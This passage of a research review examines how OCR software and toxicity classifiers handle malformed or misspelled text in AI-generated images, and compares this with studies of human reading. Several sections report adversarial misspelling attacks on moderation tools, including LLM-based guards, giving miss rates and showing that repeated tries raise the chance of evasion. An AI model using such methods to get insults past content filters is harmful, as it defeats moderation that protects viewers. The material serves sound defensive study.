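*PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the newest version of PaddleOCR, a free package from the Chinese company Baidu, reads text it has already located. The reading model takes an image of a single line of text, 48 pixels high. A neural network reduces the height to one row but keeps the left-to-right order, producing a sequence of narrow vertical strips, each represented by a list of numbers. Later layers adjust each strip's numbers using its close neighbours and then the rest of the line.

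For each strip, the model estimates the probability of every character it can output, and of a "blank" that stands for no character. The software can then take the most likely option for each strip, merge neighbouring repeats and delete the blanks. A sign that says "idiot" might produce i, i, blank, d, d, blank, i, o, o, t, which becomes "idiot". This technique is called connectionist temporal classification. EasyOCR, the program in Kumar and colleagues' pipeline, uses it too, according to *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (Khan, Ab Rahman and colleagues, 2026).

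The model cannot label a letter as malformed. If a "t" has lost its crossbar, the model has to return a "t", another character such as "l", or a blank, which removes the letter from the string. Fused letters hide the boundary between characters, so the model may return one character instead of two. Khan and colleagues give "rn" read as "m" as a common example. Warping and blur can make the reading of every strip in a word uncertain.

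Training may teach OCR software to overlook faults. When a lamp post hides part of a shop sign, the correct answer in the training data is usually the full name, so the software learns to return whole letters when only parts of them are visible. In *TextPecker*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) partly blame this kind of training for OCR software's failure to notice malformed letters. They add that generated text has many faults that ordinary training images rarely contain.

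### Spotting malformed letters

Developers often train image generators by rewarding them when OCR software reads the requested words in their pictures. Zhu and colleagues argue that a generator can earn this reward with broken letters, because the software reads them as normal ones. To build a stricter grader, they assembled about 1.4 million samples of text with labels for malformed characters. Nearly half are generated images, or areas within them, from models including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image. Annotators corrected the OCR output for these and marked each malformed character. The team made the other samples artificially, many by deleting, swapping and adding strokes in Chinese characters.

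The team then trained two vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, and called the result TextPecker. The test set has 1,061 samples and two tasks. One is to report the malformed characters, and a model passes if its count is close enough to the annotators'. If they marked ten characters, any count from 7 to 14 passes. The other task is to transcribe the legible text. These are the results for whole images with English text, where an F1 score of 1 would be perfect:

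| Model | Type | F1 for malformed characters | Legible text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | Specialist OCR | 0 | 72% |
| GOT-OCR 2.0 | Specialist OCR | 0 | 61% |
| MonkeyOCR | Specialist OCR | 0 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | VLM | 0.17 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VLM | 0.11 | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VLM | 0.03 | 81% |
| InternVL3-8B | VLM | 0.18 | 76% |
| TextPecker, built on InternVL3-8B | VLM with special training | 0.87 | 94% |

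The zeros are little evidence of how well the OCR programs read, because the programs have no symbol for a malformed letter and would score zero even if they read every damaged word as a person would. Their scores for Chinese were barely higher, between 0.008 and 0.025. The last column matters more for a filter. PP-OCRv5, the previous version of PaddleOCR's models, failed to recover 28% of the legible English text.

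GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered even less text, possibly in part because the VLMs were told to transcribe the text and mark malformed letters in the same answer. A model that wrongly marked a well-formed letter would lose it from the transcription. Qwen3-VL spotted almost no malformed letters and recovered more text than any other model without special training. InternVL3's F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.87 after training on the team's samples, which suggests that VLMs mainly lacked suitable examples.

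The labels don't quite match the filtering problem. The instructions reserve the marker for characters that are both malformed and unrecognisable. A bent "t" that people can still recognise might therefore carry no marker, although it could make the pipeline miss an insult.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, set similar tasks in October with 1,000 different images, half of them containing malformed characters. The same three OCR programs scored zero at reporting these characters, this time in Chinese as well. Newer VLMs did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had, with F1 scores in English of 0.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.26 for GPT-5.5. TextPecker scored 0.59, well below its 0.87 in the earlier test, and the team's own model, TextDART, scored 0.78. The two studies count matches differently, so the size of the drop is approximate. But each team's model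 outscored the others on that team's images, which probably resemble the model's training data.

Reading improved more clearly. PP-OCRv5 recovered 80% of the legible English text in these images, GPT-5.5 recovered 86% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 89%.

### When software corrects what it reads

According to Zhu and colleagues, OCR software and VLMs may fail on malformed text by "correcting" it into normal text or by ignoring it. The team's scores don't separate the two failures, but there are other studies of each.

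OCR software can correct a distorted letter because of a language prior, an expectation of which words are likely. It can also do so without one, if "t" is the closest shape to a bent "t" among the characters it can output. *Detached Skip-Links and R-Probe* (2026) draws a similar distinction for VLMs. A model that reads "appie" as "apple" may have lost the visual detail that separates the two, or it may have kept the detail and still produced the real word.

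Researchers can isolate the language prior by printing nonsense in perfect letters. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), a study of ancient Greek editions, explains that a system relying on a language prior will turn the nonsense into real words instead of copying it. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, compared 13 OCR programs and VLMs on ordinary English pages and on pages of random letters. PP-OCRv5 lost only 4.9 percentage points of precision on the random letters and still reached 89.5%. Models that go from image to text in a single step mostly lost 40 to 60 points. DeepSeek-OCR had the largest drop, 68 points, at its most compressed setting, which keeps the least visual detail.

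DeepSeek-OCR also corrected words whose letters the researchers had scrambled, returning "already" for "ayreadl", for example. When the researchers swapped two letters in a tenth of the words on each page, precision fell by about 10 points at the most compressed setting and 4 at the most detailed one. This difference may matter for small lettering on a distant sign, which gives any model little detail.

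Given these results, PP-OCRv5 seems less likely to rely on a language prior than the single-step models GOT-OCR and MonkeyOCR. It probably reads a bent letter as a normal one mainly because of the letter's shape, though language may still have some influence. Developers train its successor, PP-OCRv6, with a second component that acts as an implicit language model, then remove that component before use.

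VLMs also don't correct text consistently. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 17 programs on 175 microfilmed pages from the Uruguayan dictatorship. They told the models that accepted instructions to preserve the original spelling. Qwen 3.6 still corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. DocTR, a traditional OCR program, didn't appear to correct spelling, though it made ordinary reading errors.

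OCR software's spelling corrections can help or hinder moderation. If the software turns a damaged "idiot" back into "idiot", the classifier receives the normal spelling and will probably flag it. The software can also correct a deliberate misspelling, which a faithful OCR program would pass on unchanged. But if it changes the damaged word to "idiom", the insult gets through. It could also turn a misprinted "idiom" into "idiot" and cause a harmless poster to be blocked.

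Suppose the classifier flags 40% of damaged strings, as in one of the earlier worked examples, and all correctly spelled insults. Out of 100 damaged copies of "idiot", it flags 40 if the OCR software corrects nothing. If the software restores 30 of them, turns 30 into "idiom" and leaves 40 alone, the classifier flags the 30 restored copies and 16 of those left alone, or 46 in total. More generally, let *a* be the share of damaged strings that the classifier flags, *r* the share that the software restores and *h* the share that it turns into harmless words. Correction then raises the detection rate when

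*r* / *h* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

With *a* at 0.4, the software has to restore more than two insults for every three it changes into harmless words. With *a* at 0.8, it has to restore more than four for every one, so correction is riskier when the classifier already detects misspelled insults.

Nobody has measured *r* and *h* for offensive words. None of these OCR studies ran a toxicity classifier on the extracted text or counted missed insults, so they can't show whether correction helps a filter overall. Offensive words may be harder to restore than ordinary ones if they are rare in a model's training text.

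### Text that the software leaves out

An insult that OCR software fails to detect is missed unless another check catches it. To measure how often software overlooks text, Hu and colleagues compared the areas where each program found text with the areas annotators had outlined. An image passed if the overlap covered at least half of the two areas combined. PP-OCRv5 passed on 90% of the 400 English images, GPT-5.5 on 75% and MonkeyOCR on 59%. The published precision and recall imply that PP-OCRv5 found no text in 2 of the 400 images, and MonkeyOCR found none in 75.

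An image can pass this measure when the software finds the large text but misses the small text, such as an insult printed under a poster's headline. When the required overlap rose to three quarters, PP-OCRv5 passed on only 63% of the images, although loosely drawn boxes could account for some of the failures.

Software may also find a word and then discard it because its confidence is low. PaddleOCR can report confidence as the average probability of the characters it returns. If four letters of "idiot" have a probability of 0.99 and the bent "t" has 0.5, the average is still about 0.89, so the word would pass most cut-offs. Blur that lowers every letter to 0.5 lowers the average to 0.5. A cut-off should therefore mostly remove words that are unclear throughout. People may still be able to read some of these words, especially when the rest of the picture makes them easy to guess.

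In Gardella and colleagues' tests, some VLMs skipped passages at the beginning, middle or end of a page, and others got stuck repeating themselves after a long row of dots. Several also invented words for areas with no readable text, even when instructed to mark such areas as illegible, and different models invented different words for the same area. In a filter, an invented word could cause a false positive on an image with no legible text.

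### Which characters OCR confuses

Khan and colleagues sorted the errors that EasyOCR, Tesseract and TrOCR made on random strings in ten ordinary fonts:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Visually similar characters | 41.2% |
| Numbers confused with letters | 23.9% |
| Special characters misread | 17.1% |
| Missing characters | 13.3% |
| Upper and lower case confused | 4.5% |

The most common mistake was reading a capital "I" as a number, another letter or a vertical line. The software could make this mistake twice in the word "IDIOT" written in capitals. It also misread lower-case "o", often as another round letter.

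EasyOCR read 88.7% of the characters correctly on average, even with well-formed letters on clean backgrounds. If errors were independent, it would read a five-letter word correctly only about 55% of the time. It should do better on ordinary words, because the test strings mixed letters with numbers and symbols and had no familiar letter sequences to help the software.

The test was also small. Every accuracy figure before correction is a multiple of 1/38, so each font was probably tested on a string of 38 characters. The paper reports identical accuracy for Tesseract and EasyOCR in every font, but 59 errors for Tesseract and 79 for EasyOCR. The breakdown is a rough guide to the kinds of mistakes OCR makes on clean text. Malformed letters could produce a different mix, perhaps with more missing characters.

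The choice of program matters more on poor images. On the Uruguayan microfilm, EasyOCR had the highest median character error rate of the 17 programs, at 20.7%, compared with 8.2% for PP-OCRv5 and 1.7% for Qwen 3.6 in its best setting. The gap suggests that another program might have avoided some of the misses in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, although microfilm isn't generated art.

### How clear generated text has become

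Many of TextPecker's images come from old generators, so the images are better evidence of how OCR handles bad letters than of how often bad letters occur. Hong and Zhou (2026) report more favourable results in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*. They asked generators to reproduce 500 Wikipedia passages, cut to between 64 and 512 words, as black text on a white page.

PaddleOCR and DeepSeek-OCR both read the pages from five generator settings. Their character error rates differed by no more than 2.3 percentage points for four of the five. For GPT Image 1.5 at medium quality, for example, the rates were 9.1% and 9.6%. The exception was FLUX.2, which added so much text of its own that both rates were above 100%. Since DeepSeek-OCR relies on language much more than PaddleOCR does, the similar rates suggest that most of the errors were in the images. The programs could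 still disagree about individual words, and both might read the same malformed letter as a normal one.

Hong and Zhou also had GPT-4.1 estimate how many characters were clear, whether or not they were correct. Its estimates broadly agreed with human ratings of 400 images.

| Generator | Clear characters | Pages with every character clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5, medium quality | 99.8% | 90.5% |
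| FLUX.2 Pro | 99.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 98.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT Image 1.5, low quality | 97.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 88.2% | 41.6% |

Unclear letters seem to come in clusters. If GPT Image 1.5 at medium quality scattered its 0.2% of unclear characters at random, only about 22% of its pages would be fully clear, assuming five letters per word, but 90.5% were. This supports the earlier suspicion that treating letter errors as independent makes the pipeline look worse than it is.

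However, plain type on a white page is easy for OCR to read, and the study did not test graffiti, neon signs or lettering on clothes. Long passages are also harder to generate than a single word on a board, so the percentages don't apply directly to short insults.

Text that the prompt didn't ask for may be much less clear. Hu and colleagues scored the letter shapes in images whose prompts specified the wording, and in images where text was natural but optional, such as book covers. On a scale from 0 to 1, English text from Qwen-Image-2512 scored 0.90 when the prompt specified it and 0.25 when the model added it unprompted. The scale is strict, since text scores zero once roughly a fifth of its characters are malformed, and the team used its own model to do the scoring. Still, the gap suggests that OCR will have the most trouble with words that a check on the prompt can't catch. Many of those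 words are probably too garbled for people to read either.

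## Tests of toxicity classifiers on misspelled words

If OCR misreads "idiot" on a board as "idiof", only the toxicity classifier can still catch the insult. Few researchers have tested classifiers on single words with one wrong letter. Most test them on whole comments, where the other words can reveal the hostility, so their results are only a rough guide to how classifiers handle a single misspelled word on a board.

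### How one letter changes the input

The simplest classifier is a word list. It flags a string that exactly matches an entry, so "idiof" passes.

Detoxify, the classifier in Kumar and colleagues' pipeline, is a neural network from the company Unitary. Before the network runs, a subword tokeniser cuts the text into pieces, as an image generator's text encoder does with a prompt. The pieces come from a fixed vocabulary, usually with tens of thousands of entries. The original version of Detoxify uses a language model called BERT, whose tokeniser works in steps:

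1. It finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word.
2. It replaces those letters with the entry's identification number and repeats the search on the remaining letters.
3. The network then looks up a list of numbers for each piece, and its later layers combine the pieces.

"Idiot" is common enough to have its own entry in the tokeniser's vocabulary, so it stays in one piece. That piece occurs in many comments that people labelled toxic, so the classifier learns to associate it with a high score. "Idiof" has no entry, and the tokeniser might split it into "id", "io" and "f", depending on its vocabulary. Those pieces occur in many harmless words, and their combination is so rare that the classifier has little chance to learn to link it to an insult. It may still recognise the word, especially if its training data contained similar misspellings. If OCR returns "idiom"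 instead, the tokeniser produces a familiar piece with a harmless meaning.

Other classifiers work directly on letters or bytes. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe one that Google's Jigsaw unit built for Perspective, its free service for scoring comments. An unaccented English letter takes up one byte. At each position *i* in the text, the model forms blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, and gives each block size *b* a weight *p*. It then combines the blocks' numerical representations *x* into

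*x̂ᵢ* = Σ *p*(*b*, *i*) *x*(*b*, *i*),

where the weights at each position add up to 1. The model learns the weights during training, so it can group letters in whatever way helps it detect toxicity. From "idiof" it receives four of the five original letters in their original order. But the same is true of "idiom", so a byte-level model still has to learn which changes of letter matter.

### Errors that strike at random

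Lees and colleagues tested this model on English comments in which a program had randomly replaced letters with readable substitutes. The chance of replacing each letter ranged from 0 to 50%. A five-letter word has a 59% chance of staying intact when the replacement rate is 10%, and a 17% chance when it is 30%.

The byte-level model, the existing Perspective service and two subword models performed about equally on unaltered comments. All four did worse as the share of altered letters rose, but the byte-level model stayed ahead throughout. After training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, the byte-level model recovered its original score of 86.0, while mT5, a subword model, reached 84.5, about 2 points below its original score. These scores are the chance, in percent, that a model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one.

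The substitutes imitated deliberate disguises, but nobody chose them to fool a particular classifier. In that respect they resemble OCR errors, which are unintentional. The test suggests that a classifier can learn to cope with random errors if its training data contains errors of the same kind.

Jigsaw deployed a larger version of the model in December 2021, but only for ten new languages, and English stayed on an older model at the time. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and the company won't help users move to another tool. After that, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat the many published measurements that used it.

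A program generated the misspellings in Jigsaw's test, and people may misspell words differently. For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) collected misspellings that people had written online and found that they had different characteristics from the algorithm-generated ones in earlier collections of toxic text. A classifier that handles artificial errors well may therefore still misclassify text that contains real ones.

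### Errors that someone chooses

A person who misspells a word on purpose can try again after a failure, which makes a classifier's average performance a poor guide. Suppose a classifier misses a share *m* of the altered spellings of a word. One random error gets past it with probability *m*, but at least one of *k* independent random tries gets past with probability

1 − (1 − *m*)*ᵏ*.

If *m* is 1%, the chance of at least one miss is about 10% in ten tries and 63% in a hundred. Someone who could test all 383 strings within one edit of "idiotic" would expect about four to get past the filter. Testing is slower with an image generator, because each attempt requires a new picture and the generator may not draw the requested spelling. The service can also detect an account that keeps triggering the filter.

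Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured this worst case with classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Their program tried single-letter edits on each review until the label changed or there were no edits left to try. For two edits, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched for a second.

| What the classifier works on | No edits | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
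|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Letters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Subwords, after a word recogniser | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The percentages are the shares of reviews classified correctly, so with one edit per review, BERT did worse than random guessing. People had little trouble with the same edits. Of 50 altered reviews that had fooled a classifier, 48 still conveyed the original opinion.

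The model that works on letters did worst, which seems to contradict Jigsaw's results. But Lees and colleagues measured how well a model performs on typical altered text, while Pruthi and colleagues measured whether any alteration could make it fail. A model that works on whole words treats every unknown word alike, so most edits have the same effect and an attacker gains little by trying another. Models that work on letters or subwords receive a different input for almost every edit, which gives an attacker more chances to find one that works. Whole-word models are still a bad choice for a filter, because they discard a misspelled insult, and a board may contain no other words.

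Training BERT on random misspellings didn't help against misspellings chosen to cause errors. After one such edit, its accuracy was 45.8% without this training and 41.0% with it. Training on edits that had caused it to misclassify text raised accuracy only to 47.0%.

The word recogniser in the last row, a separate model, worked much better. It guesses each intended word from its first and last letters, the unordered letters in between and the surrounding words. The most robust version replaced any word it couldn't identify with "a", although another version made fewer recognition errors. The replacement helped because it limited an attacker's options. Out of 100 alterations, the classifier received about 11 distinct inputs, compared with 30 when the recogniser passed unknown words through.

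A filter for insults couldn't safely use that design, because if the recogniser failed to identify "idiof", it would pass the classifier a harmless "a" instead. The test also never changed the first or last letter of a word, but an image generator can distort any letter, including the final "t" of "idiot".

### Alterations that work on several classifiers

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 automatic methods for altering toxic comments against three toxicity classifiers they had built. The methods change letters, replace whole words, or do both. The team removed examples that were duplicates, had poor grammar or were no longer toxic, which left 264,672 of about 937,000. They then ran a test portion of these through four other moderation tools without adapting the examples to them. This is close to the situation of a person who has one try at getting past a filter but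 knows what has worked on others.

The team also altered harmless text until its own classifiers wrongly flagged it, then ran the altered text through the same four tools. Each cell shows the figure for comments from Wikipedia discussion pages first, then the figure for tweets.

| Tool | Altered toxic text missed | Altered harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 36%, 36% | 81%, 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 22%, 36% | 33%, 2% |
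| Llama Guard | 77%, 67% | 3%, 3% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | 9%, 7% | 60%, 50% |

Detoxify's 36% doesn't show how often it misses OCR errors, because the examples had already fooled similar classifiers and many contain replaced words instead of misspelled ones. The figures for harmless text are also far from everyday false positive rates for the same reason, and those for tweets come from only 126 examples. Some of Llama Guard's misses may come from its narrower definition of harm, since a rude comment doesn't necessarily break the rules the model was designed to enforce.

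The most useful result for an OCR pipeline comes from a separate experiment that retrained a version of Detoxify. The model missed 54% of altered toxic text before the team trained it on such examples and 23% afterwards, but the share of altered harmless text it flagged rose from about 2% to 23%. It had apparently learned to flag odd wording itself. When the team balanced the training data with altered harmless text, the model still missed 23% of the altered toxic text but wrongly flagged only 4% of the altered harmless text. That 4% appears to be 5 texts out of 126, so the exact rate is uncertain. The retrained model's F1 score on ordinary comments was also slightly lower, at 82.4 instead of 84.0.

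OCR misreads both harmless words and insults, so a classifier trained only on misread insults might block harmless images, such as a birthday card with a misshapen letter.

### Training for disguises that don't exist yet

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, found a similarly large benefit from training on disguised text. Language experts studied how people disguise Korean in online reviews and turned the patterns into rules. A program then applied two to four types of disguise to each sentence. A multilingual classifier the team trained on normal toxic and neutral sentences reached an F1 score of 95 on normal text but 54 on disguised text. Training on disguised sentences raised the score on disguised text to 90 without lowering the score on normal text. A multilingual model from Unitary improved from 70 to 85 on disguised text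 after the same change.

But the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the 90 doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a disguise the experts hadn't listed. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main weakness of existing detectors. A classifier trained on one kind of misspelling handles that kind well but does poorly on new kinds, and training it on a new kind tends to make it worse at the old one.

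Their system updates the classifier each time a new kind of misspelling appears. A large language model (LLM) first lists possible meanings of the altered text and signs of toxicity, and the classifier combines this list with the original text. Training also suppresses features that push the score towards both "toxic" and "harmless", since they don't help to tell the two apart. To limit how much the classifier forgets, the system keeps some old examples and trains the new version to represent them as the previous version did. Someone still has to notice each new kind of misspelling and label examples of it, so the classifier will always lag behind the people who invent them. OCR noise doesn't adapt to the classifier, although it can change when an operator switches to a different image generator or OCR program.

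Some weaknesses may take less work to fix. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, examined attention heads, the many small components that pass information between words in a language model. On deliberately altered text, switching off a single head raised the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier by as much as 70 percentage points, and that of Llama Guard 2 by 37. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.6 points at most. A persistent attacker could search for new alterations that fool the repaired model, but OCR errors would not adapt to the repair.

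### Whether language models have closed the gap

General-purpose LLMs learn from huge amounts of text with many typos, and can consider what the writer of an odd string meant. In the *TaeBench* tests, the filter based on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, missed far less of the altered toxic text than the specialised classifiers did.

Toxicity in altered Chinese text has been harder to detect. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, altered about 2,500 toxic comments in eight ways, discarded versions that native speakers found hard to read, and tested nine LLMs on the rest. With instructions in Chinese, OpenAI's o3-mini caught 92% of the original comments and 70% of the altered ones. Qwen-turbo, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the smallest drop, from 91% to 86%. GPT-4o caught 73% of the altered comments with instructions in Chinese, but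 only 44% with instructions in English.

Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on their disguised Korean sentences, with five worked examples in the prompt. Small classifiers trained on disguised text performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1 or better.

These results don't transfer directly to "idiof". Chinese and Korean allow disguises that have no English equivalent, and each altered text had more wrong with it than one letter. Much stronger models have also replaced the ones tested, including GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025. A current LLM would probably recognise most English insults with one wrong letter, but no published test of the 2026 models on isolated misspelled words has turned up.

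Even a perfect reader couldn't tell from "idiof" alone whether the board said "idiot" or "idiom", so an LLM that catches more misread insults will probably block more harmless images too. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with online comments when they tried to improve GPT-4o-mini. Without help, the model caught 51% to 73% of harmful comments, depending on which of three kinds of alteration they contained, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless ones. After further training on ten examples, it caught at least 95% of each kind but wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless comments. If a service made a million harmless images and a fifth contained writing, false flags at those rates would rise from about 5,400 to 61,000. The real numbers would probably be lower, since harmless comments from a collection of online abuse are harder to judge than greeting cards.

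Putting ten examples of each kind in the prompt worked better than training. The model then caught between 87% and 92% of the altered comments, and false flags rose only to 4.0%. But native speakers who checked a sample of its answers found that its interpretation of the text was wrong in 30% to 73% of cases, depending on the alteration. A model that flags text for the wrong reason may not do as well on other misspellings.

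### Delay and price

Specialised classifiers are fast and cheap to run. The smaller of Jigsaw's two byte-level models has 102 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and took a median of 45 milliseconds per request in load tests. The larger has 268 million and took about 200 milliseconds in service. The version of Llama Guard tested in *TaeBench* has 7 billion, so each step of its computation takes roughly 26 times as much work as the larger Jigsaw model's. An LLM that writes out an explanation takes longer still. A second's delay may be acceptable when the image took several seconds to generate, but the operator pays for the extra computation on every image that contains writing.

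*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial text moderation services, lists prices of $0.0001 per 100 characters at Amazon and $0.0005 at Google. At those rates, checking a million short strings would cost about $100 to $500. OpenAI's moderation service was free.

An operator could save money by running a cheap classifier first and sending only uncertain cases to an LLM. The audit describes a similar arrangement in which people review comments with scores near the threshold. But many misread insults would never reach the LLM, because they can get very low scores, as in the examples from Stable Diffusion 3. It might be better to send the LLM every string that isn't in a dictionary, whatever its score. That would include "idiof" and many names and brands, but not misreadings that happen to be real words.

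## Experiments comparing human and machine reading

When OCR reads "idiot" as "idiof", a person looking at the image still sees the stem of the "t" and knows that few English words begin with "idio". Psychologists have studied how readers combine letter shapes with their knowledge of words for more than a century, mostly by flashing words on a screen or misspelling them on purpose. More recently, AI researchers have given people and models the same pictures to read.

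### Why a letter is easier to see in a word

People identify letters in a briefly shown word more accurately than letters in a random string. For a long time, guessing was a possible explanation, since someone who sees only "WOR" can guess that the last letter is a "D".

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Reicher ran an experiment in which participants couldn't work out a letter from the rest of the word. *Processes in Word Recognition* (Wheeler, 1970) describes the design. The screen showed a word such as "WORD" for an instant, then covered it with a pattern and displayed two letters, "D" and "K". Participants had to choose which one had been in the last position. "WORK" is also a word, so seeing "WOR" didn't help. Participants still did about 8% better when the letter had been part of a word than when it had appeared alone, even though they had four letters to process instead of one.

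Wheeler then tested five simpler explanations, including that people pick whichever letter makes the more common word and that a single letter is harder to locate on the screen. The test used 48 sets of words, each built around a word like "READ", in which changing any one letter gives another word ("HEAD", "ROAD", "REND", "REAL"). Each word in a pair was shown on a separate trial, so guessing the more common word would help on one trial and hurt on the other. None of the five explanations accounted for the results, and letters in words kept a 10% advantage. Mezrich later found a 6.1% advantage under similar conditions. Psychologists call this advantage the word superiority effect.

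"Idiot" and "idiom" would make a suitable pair for this experiment. The effect suggests that the letters "idio" help a reader see the last letter, even though they fit both words.

But Reicher's participants saw intact letters for an instant, while someone looking at a generated picture can study a damaged letter for as long as they like. The effect also depends on a clear display. According to *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981), single letters can become easier to identify than letters in words when the text is indistinct or low in contrast. Researchers therefore can't use the size of the effect to predict how well people read a faint or smudged insult.

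### How letters and words may support each other

McClelland and Rumelhart explained the effect with a computer model that has three levels, for the strokes of letters, whole letters and whole words. Each letter and word has a unit with a level of activation. A vertical stroke activates the letters that contain one and suppresses those that don't. Active letters activate the words that contain them in the right position, and active words suppress each other. Active words also send activation back to their own letters, which makes those letters easier to perceive.

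At each step, the model adds up the support that a unit receives from other active units and subtracts the opposition, with a weight on each connection. If the result *n* is positive, the unit's activation *a* changes to

*a*′ = *a* − *θ*(*a* − *r*) + *n*(*M* − *a*).

Here *r* is the unit's resting level, which is higher for common words; *θ* is the rate at which activation fades; and *M* is the maximum activation, set to 1.

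The published version covers only four-letter words, but the same steps can apply to "idiot" with a damaged "t". As an example with invented numbers, suppose the four clear letters have raised "idiot" and "idiom" to an activation of 0.20 each, the resting level is 0, and the fading rate is 0.10. The stem of the "t" supports "idiot" and counts against "idiom", so *n* is 0.30 for "idiot" and 0.10 for "idiom". After one step, "idiot" rises to 0.42 and "idiom" to 0.26. In later steps, "idiot" suppresses "idiom" and strengthens the "t".

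The model keeps using partial evidence about the last letter until it selects a word. The basic pipeline discards that evidence when OCR outputs a single string, so the classifier gets no information that "f" was barely more likely than "t".

The model reproduces many laboratory results, but that doesn't prove that people read this way. McClelland acknowledged in a later review that the model missed some patterns in the data that simple probability models captured. Those simpler models work much like the spelling corrector described earlier. Both kinds of model give the reader a language prior and imply that people will sometimes restore the wrong word, for example by reading a smudged "idiom" as "idiot".

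### The cost of jumbled and substituted letters

A message that spread online in the early 2000s cited a nonexistent study by Cambridge researchers to claim that the order of letters in a word hardly matters, as long as the first and last stay in place. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, which does study reading in Cambridge, pointed out that the message was easy to read partly because its words were only mildly jumbled. Turning "Cambridge" into "Cragdimbe" follows the same rule but makes the word much harder to read.

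Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured how much swapped letters slow reading. They tracked the eye movements of 30 students at Durham University who read 80 sentences. In the altered sentences, they swapped neighbouring letters in about 40% of the words. The students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. Swaps inside words reduced this to 227, swaps at the end to 189 and swaps at the beginning to 163. The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said they hadn't understood a few of the words.

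Rayner and colleagues also cite a 1975 experiment in which wrong letters replaced the right ones. The table shows both sets of results converted to reading time, with normal text set to 1.

| Position of the change | Neighbouring letters swapped | Replaced by a similar letter | Replaced by a dissimilar letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the word | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| End | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Beginning | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |

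The columns come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. The figures for swaps are averages that include many unaltered words. If the whole delay fell on the altered words, each altered word took about 1.3 times as long to read as usual with an internal swap and 2.4 times as long with a swap at the beginning.

Under the definition of edit distance that Kumar and colleagues use, swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits and replacing a letter counts as one, yet the swaps slowed readers less. Edit distance also ignores a letter's position and shape, both of which affect how people read. A filter that treats every string within one edit alike will therefore poorly reflect what people can read.

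A rendering error usually resembles a replaced letter more than a swap. A bent "t" that keeps most of its shape probably fits best in the column for similar letters. Replacement also harmed comprehension, except when the new letter looked like the original and was inside the word.

Slower reading does little to protect the viewer. At 255 words a minute, a word takes about a quarter of a second, so even reading it four times as slowly adds less than a second. Someone who glances at a board has time to read a damaged insult if they can recognise it at all. However, a single word lacks the context of a sentence, so some damaged words that are readable in a sentence may not be readable alone.

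### Digits that look like letters

Deliberate misspellings often replace letters with similarly shaped digits or symbols. In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (2008), Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras tested whether readers automatically treat such digits as letters. Their participants were 28 students in one experiment and 24 in another, all native Spanish speakers with no previous knowledge of this style of writing.

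On each trial, the screen showed a row of hash marks for half a second, a string for 50 milliseconds and then a normal word or an invented one. Participants pressed a button to indicate whether the last item was a real word. The string was too brief for them to read consciously, but it could speed up their answer if their brains had begun to process it as the same word. For "MATERIAL", for example, the string might be "M4T3R14L". These are the average response times in milliseconds for the 240 real words:

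| String shown first | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same word | 651 | 558 |
| The word with digits that resemble its letters | 655 | 563 |
| The word with symbols that resemble its letters | 649 | 556 |
| The word with some letters replaced by other letters | 668 | 607 |
| The word with digits that don't resemble its letters | not tested | 599 |
| The word with symbols that don't resemble its letters | not tested | 581 |

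Digits that resembled letters worked almost as well as the word itself. The difference was 4 or 5 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from chance. Digits of the wrong shape slowed responses by another 36 milliseconds, so the benefit came from visual resemblance.

Most text classifiers have no access to the visual resemblance between "3" and "E". They can learn that people substitute one for the other only from examples in their training data, whereas Perea and colleagues' participants needed no such examples.

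However, the experiment measured how much faster people recognised a normal word after seeing its disguised form. The intact word always followed, so the experiment didn't test whether people could identify the disguised word without seeing the original. The words were also fairly common, and Perea and colleagues suggest the effect might shrink when several digits appear in a row.

### People's judgments of ToxicBench images

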